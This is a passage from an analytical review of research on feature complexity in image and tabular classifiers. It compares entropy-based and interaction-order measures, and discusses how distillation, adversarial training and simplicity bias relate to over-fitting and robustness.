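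Ren and colleagues also used the components to explain why two ways of shrinking a network are effective. They compared a ResNet-32 with a compressed version and with a distilled one, a smaller network trained to copy the output of the original's last residual block.

In the compressed network, the simple components were less effective and more over-fitted than in the original. But all seven compressed networks in the prediction test, four of them ResNet-32s, were more accurate than their originals, by 0.41 to 4.01 points. The two measures for simple components are therefore a poor guide to whether compression has made a network better or worse. The repeated retraining that goes with pruning may have contributed to the gains in accuracy.

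Ren and colleagues found that the distilled network had more low-order components than the original. Its simple components were more effective, and its complex components were more reliable and less over-fitted. The researchers conclude that distillation helps networks learn more reliable features, "which prevented over-fitting".

The first of these findings follows almost entirely from the set-up. The distilled network has the same architecture as the disentangler net with seven ReLU layers, so that net should in theory be able to reproduce the distilled network's feature in full, and anything deeper nets add must come from imperfect training. The result about complex components therefore largely concerns what the shallow nets failed to fit, and provides little information about any complex computation in the distilled network.

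The claim about over-fitting also conflicts with a number in the preprint's appendix. Ren and colleagues cite a network distilled from a ResNet-32 that had trained on 1,000 images as an example of how distillation deals with over-fitting. They report that it had "a 3.48% decrease in testing accuracy", with little effect on training accuracy. Taken literally, this means the gap between training and test accuracy grew. The preprint measures over-fitting by the gap in loss, which could still have narrowed if the distilled network was less confident in its wrong answers, but the appendix does not report the loss gap.

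"Decrease" may be a slip for "increase". The distilled network appears to have the same architecture as Φ(7) in the replacement experiment and to copy a feature from the same layer, and accuracy rose in that experiment. An increase of 3.48 points would fit both that result and the sentence about over-fitting. If "decrease" is correct, nearly the same procedure raised accuracy in one experiment and lowered it in the other, and the preprint does not explain why.

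## Later experiments that change complexity and test generalization and robustness

Ren and colleagues report no adversarial attacks in the preprint of their 2021 paper, so any claim that simple features resist attack rests on later work. In that work, members of Zhang's group trained networks to be simpler or more complex and then measured the effects. This is a stronger test than measuring complexity after training, as Ren and colleagues did in 2021. But the later papers define complexity in two new ways, neither of which uses disentangler nets.

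### Penalizing the variety of on/off patterns

A ReLU unit is on when it passes a positive number through and off when it outputs zero. The pattern of on and off units determines which weighted sum the network applies to an input. In their 2022 paper, Ren and colleagues define transformation complexity as the entropy of these patterns over all inputs:

H(Σ) = −Σ p(σ) log p(σ)

Here p(σ) is the share of inputs that produce the pattern σ. If every input produces the same pattern, the entropy is zero and the network applies the same weighted sum to all inputs. With base-2 logarithms, four equally common patterns give an entropy of 2 bits.

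Ren and colleagues call their measure based on on/off states "a more purified metric" than feature complexity, because feature values also vary with noise in the image, while the on/off states record only which weighted sum the network applied. This is a reason to prefer on/off states to raw feature values, but it has little bearing on the 2021 measure, which is about depth.

For a single layer, they prove that

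H(Σₗ) + TC(Σₗ) = Cₗ

where Cₗ adds up the entropies of the separate units and TC measures how much the units depend on one another. Two units that are each on for half of the inputs have a joint entropy of 2 bits if they are independent and 1 bit if they always agree. A layer can therefore become simpler in this sense just by becoming more redundant.

To make networks simpler, Ren and colleagues add the entropy to the training loss:

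loss = task loss + λ Σₗ H(Σₗ)

A larger λ penalizes varied patterns more heavily. Training needs gradients, which an on/off switch doesn't provide, so the method replaces the switch with a smooth approximation. It also trains a second network, in alternation with the first, to estimate how probable each pattern is. The penalty increased the time for one pass through CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20 from 64 to 218 seconds.

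They applied the penalty to the last four ReLU layers of several networks, including ResNet-20 and ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 on ten classes of Tiny ImageNet. As λ rose, the entropy usually fell, and the gap between test and training loss narrowed. In the experiment where they report test loss separately, it also fell, so the narrower gap there was not merely the result of a worse fit to the training data. However, a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean more correct answers, since it can also come from lower confidence in the wrong ones.

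Ren and colleagues also tested whether networks trained with the same λ but different starting weights learn similar features. Two simple networks could reconstruct each other's features better than two complex networks could. This comparison avoids a weakness of the 2021 reliability score, which measured every network against the same two strong references.

### Attacking the simpler networks

To measure robustness, Ren and colleagues altered each image in small steps that raised the score of a wrong class relative to the right one. They measured the size of the required alteration as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Networks trained with a larger λ usually required larger alterations.

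However, the attack continued past the first wrong answer, aiming for the wrong class's score to lead by about 40. The alteration needed for that depends on the scale of the scores. Halving every score a network outputs changes neither its answers nor the smallest alteration that changes an answer. But a lead of 40 now requires what used to be a lead of 80, so the network looks more robust. If the entropy penalty shrinks the scores, this effect could explain some of the measured improvement. Accuracy under attacks of a fixed size would be a better test.

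Ren and colleagues also approached the question from the other side, with adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to mislead it. They compared the entropy of three layers in normal and adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Training | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | normal | 3.845 | 6.079 | 6.671 |
| | adversarial | 2.979 | 4.485 | 6.573 |
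| ResNet-32 | normal | 2.718 | 5.660 | 6.817 |
| | adversarial | 2.507 | 4.370 | 6.786 |
| ResNet-44 | normal | 3.938 | 5.426 | 6.395 |
| | adversarial | 1.600 | 3.374 | 6.828 |
| LeNet | normal | 7.624 | 7.417 | 10.966 |
| | adversarial | 5.358 | 1.216 | 10.949 |

Entropy was lower after adversarial training in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was the third layer of ResNet-44, where it rose from 6.395 to 6.828. Third-layer entropy barely changed in the other three networks, so the association between robustness and low entropy comes almost entirely from the first two layers.

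The third-layer figures for LeNet, a small early network, are close to meaningless. Ren and colleagues estimate entropy from 2,000 images, so the estimate can't exceed log₂ 2,000, or 10.966. The estimate for the normal LeNet is exactly at that limit, so its true entropy could be much higher and the method would not detect it.

Adversarial alterations computed for simple networks often misled complex ones, but the reverse was rare. Ren and colleagues conclude that simple networks encode knowledge that other networks share. A difference in robustness alone might explain the pattern, because an alteration large enough to mislead a robust network has a good chance of misleading a fragile one too.

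### Limiting interactions that need a large context

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, take a different approach, based on how parts of the input work together. (This Ren is Qihan Ren, not Jie Ren.) They write v(S) for the network's score when it receives only the input variables in the set S, with average values in place of the rest. For two variables i and j, such as two patches of an image, they compute

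Δv(i, j, S) = [v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {j})] − [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

This is how much more i adds to the score when j is present. The interaction of order m is the average over all contexts S that contain exactly m other variables:

I⁽ᵐ⁾(i, j) = E over |S| = m of Δv(i, j, S)

Suppose two patches of a bird photograph each raise the score from 0 to 1 on their own, and to 3 together. Their interaction of order 0 is (3 − 1) − (1 − 0) = 1. With the rest of the bird visible, the score might be 4 with neither patch, 5 with either one and 5.5 with both. The interaction is then (5.5 − 5) − (5 − 4) = −0.5. The order describes the context in which the two patches appear together, and the same pair has an interaction at every order.

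In networks for images, text, 3D shapes and tables, Deng and colleagues found strong interactions at low and high orders and weak ones in between. They attribute this to the number of possible contexts of each size. With ten variables, a pair has one context of size 0, one of size 8 and 70 of size 4. If the contexts change the weights in unrelated directions, their effects largely cancel, and the training signal for the middle orders is weak. They prove a formula for this, assuming that the changes average to zero. The formula's curve matches real networks closely, but only after they replace the number of input variables with a much smaller effective number, which makes the match less impressive.

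To favour some orders over others, they compare the score for a large part of the input, S₂, with a scaled-up score for a smaller part inside it, S₁:

Δu = E[ v(S₂) − (r₂/r₁) v(S₁) ]

r₁ and r₂ are the shares of the input in each part. For a low-order network, they set r₁ to 0.7 and r₂ to 1, and penalize confident classifications based on Δu alone. If every variable contributed to the score separately, 70% of the input would on average give 70% of the score, so scaling it up would give the full score and Δu would be zero. The penalty therefore applies to what the network gains from variables appearing together in a large context. For a high-order network, they apply the same kind of penalty to small contexts, up to half of the input. They reward a mid-order network for classifying correctly from Δu with r₁ set to 0.3 and r₂ to 0.7.

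The results for AlexNet, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 are as follows. The last column is the sum of the other two.

| Network | Training loss | Gap between test and training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-order | 0.093 | 0.384 | 0.477 |
| Normal | 0.004 | 0.580 | 0.584 |
| High-order | 0.004 | 0.761 | 0.765 |

The gap between training and test loss is 0.196 smaller for the low-order network than for the normal network. Higher training loss accounts for 0.089 of this difference, and lower test loss accounts for the other 0.107. The VGG-16 and Tiny ImageNet experiments show the same pattern. In the experiments on tabular data, however, all the variants had similar final test accuracies, so the low-order networks had smaller gaps without being much more accurate. On images, low-order networks also made less use of the overall layout. Masking random patches hurt them no more than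 masking only the edges, whereas high-order networks did much better when the centre stayed intact.

Deng and colleagues measure robustness as accuracy under attacks of a fixed size, which avoids the scaling problem in the 2022 measurements. They tested only small fully connected networks with five or eight layers (MLP-5 and MLP-8), on two tabular datasets, Census and Commercial.

| Accuracy under attack (%) | Census, MLP-5 | Census, MLP-8 | Commercial, MLP-5 | Commercial, MLP-8 |
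|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-order | 42.40 | 44.65 | 29.76 | 28.86 |
| Normal | 38.22 | 39.33 | 27.01 | 25.92 |
| Mid-order | 15.93 | 18.10 | 23.70 | 22.55 |
| High-order | 7.31 | 2.02 | 22.00 | 20.58 |

Low-order networks are the most robust in every column, scoring about 3 to 5 points higher than normal ones, but they are still not robust in any practical sense. The standard Census task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. About three quarters of the people in the dataset don't, so a program that always answered "no" would score about 75% under any attack.

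Deng and colleagues conclude that networks are vulnerable to attack mainly because of high-order interactions. The results for mid-order networks, whose interactions are strongest at middle orders, fit this conclusion less well. On Census, these networks are less than half as accurate under attack as normal networks, even though normal networks have strong high-order interactions. Having strong low-order interactions may matter more for robustness than having weak high-order ones.

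### How the three measures can disagree

These results would support the robustness of the simple components from 2021 if low entropy or low interaction order implied low complexity order. The papers prove neither implication, and small examples show that neither holds in general.

Take a single ReLU unit with n inputs, each of which is 1 when present and 0 when masked:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ − (n − 1))

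The AND function of n inputs outputs 1 if all the inputs are present and 0 otherwise. It needs one nonlinear layer, and its output has an entropy of at most 1 bit. But two inputs interact only when all the others are present, so the only interaction is of the highest possible order, n − 2. The next table compares it with two other functions.

| Function | Nonlinear layers needed | Entropy of on/off states | Interactions |
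|---|---|---|---|
| One unit that responds only to all n inputs together | 1 | at most 1 bit | highest order only |
| A sum of very jagged functions, one for each input | many, if the layers are narrow | high | none |
| ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x | 0 | 1 bit, if x is positive half the time | none |

The last row also shows that entropy depends on how a network computes a function, because the same function written as x has zero entropy.

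An experiment from 2022 suggests that entropy and the share of high-order components don't always move together in trained networks. Ren and colleagues trained networks to copy untrained ones of increasing depth, as in the 2021 test with random networks, but with up to 31 ReLU layers. As the task grew harder, entropy in copying networks with residual shortcuts rose, levelled off and then began to fall, which they call a ceiling on complexity. In the 2021 test, by contrast, the share of high-order components was larger for harder tasks, up to a depth of 80. The architectures differed, so the two results don't strictly conflict. Running the disentangler nets on networks trained with different values of λ would show directly whether the entropy penalty also removes high-order components.

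### Fragility from relying on simple features

Other researchers have blamed neural networks' fragility on their preference for simple features. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which several features each predict the label on their own. They call a feature simple if it can separate the classes using a decision boundary with few straight pieces. In a typical dataset, one of the 50 features needs one straight piece, while each of the other 49 needs four.

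The trained networks relied only on the simplest feature. They still separated the classes perfectly when Shah and colleagues shuffled the values of all the complex features, but their performance fell to chance when the simple one was shuffled. Four standard architectures also used only the digit in images that joined a handwritten digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph of a car or truck. One of them, GoogLeNet, could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone.

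This makes the networks easy to attack, since an attacker has to alter only one feature. If a classifier averaged the evidence from all d features, the attacker would have to alter many of them, and the total change needed would grow in proportion to √d. Relying on the simplest feature can also reduce ordinary accuracy. When Shah and colleagues added noise to that feature so that it allowed at most 95% accuracy, the networks stayed at about 95%, even though the complex features allowed 100%.

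Morwani, Batra and colleagues point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) that such demonstrations use partly artificial data because the field has no general definition of a feature. The effect is probably less extreme in natural photographs, which rarely contain one cue that is both perfectly reliable and far simpler than the rest.

The findings of Shah and colleagues are compatible with those of Deng and colleagues. The robust classifier averages all the features by adding up a separate function of each one, so the features don't interact. They don't interact in the fragile classifier either, since it uses only one. Suppressing high-order interactions therefore doesn't force a network to rely on a single cue. Shah and colleagues also found that adversarial training made networks somewhat more robust by getting them to combine several simple features, but the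 networks still ignored the complex ones. This fits the lower entropy of adversarially trained networks in the 2022 table, but it also means that the networks in Shah and colleagues' experiments were less robust than the data allowed.

A theoretical result is harder to reconcile with the 2022 findings. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) study a network with one layer of ReLU units that sorts inputs into two classes. The inputs form k clusters, whose centres are at right angles to one another and √d from the origin, where d is the number of input variables. Each class contains several clusters. Li and colleagues prove that ordinary training leads each unit to respond to an average of the cluster centres instead of to any one of them.

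A unit tuned to the average of a class's clusters is easier to disrupt than one tuned to a single cluster. If the class has q clusters, the averaged unit gives a response of d/q to each centre. Changing the input by a length δ in the direction opposite the average lowers this response by δ√(d/q), so a change of length √(d/q) cancels it. A unit tuned to one centre responds to it with d and loses δ√d, so cancelling its response takes a change of length √d. Li and colleagues prove that a network of units tuned to single centres is more robust by a factor that grows with √k. They also prove that training reaches an equally robust solution if the labels identify the cluster as well as the class, and they report supporting experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

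Both networks have a single nonlinear layer, so complexity order can't distinguish the fragile one from the robust one. Transformation complexity distinguishes them but ranks them in the wrong order, with the robust network higher. In the ideal case, the fragile network's averaging units produce two on/off patterns, one for each class, so its entropy is 1 bit if the classes are equally common. The robust network has a separate pattern for each cluster, so its entropy is 4 bits with 16 equally common clusters.
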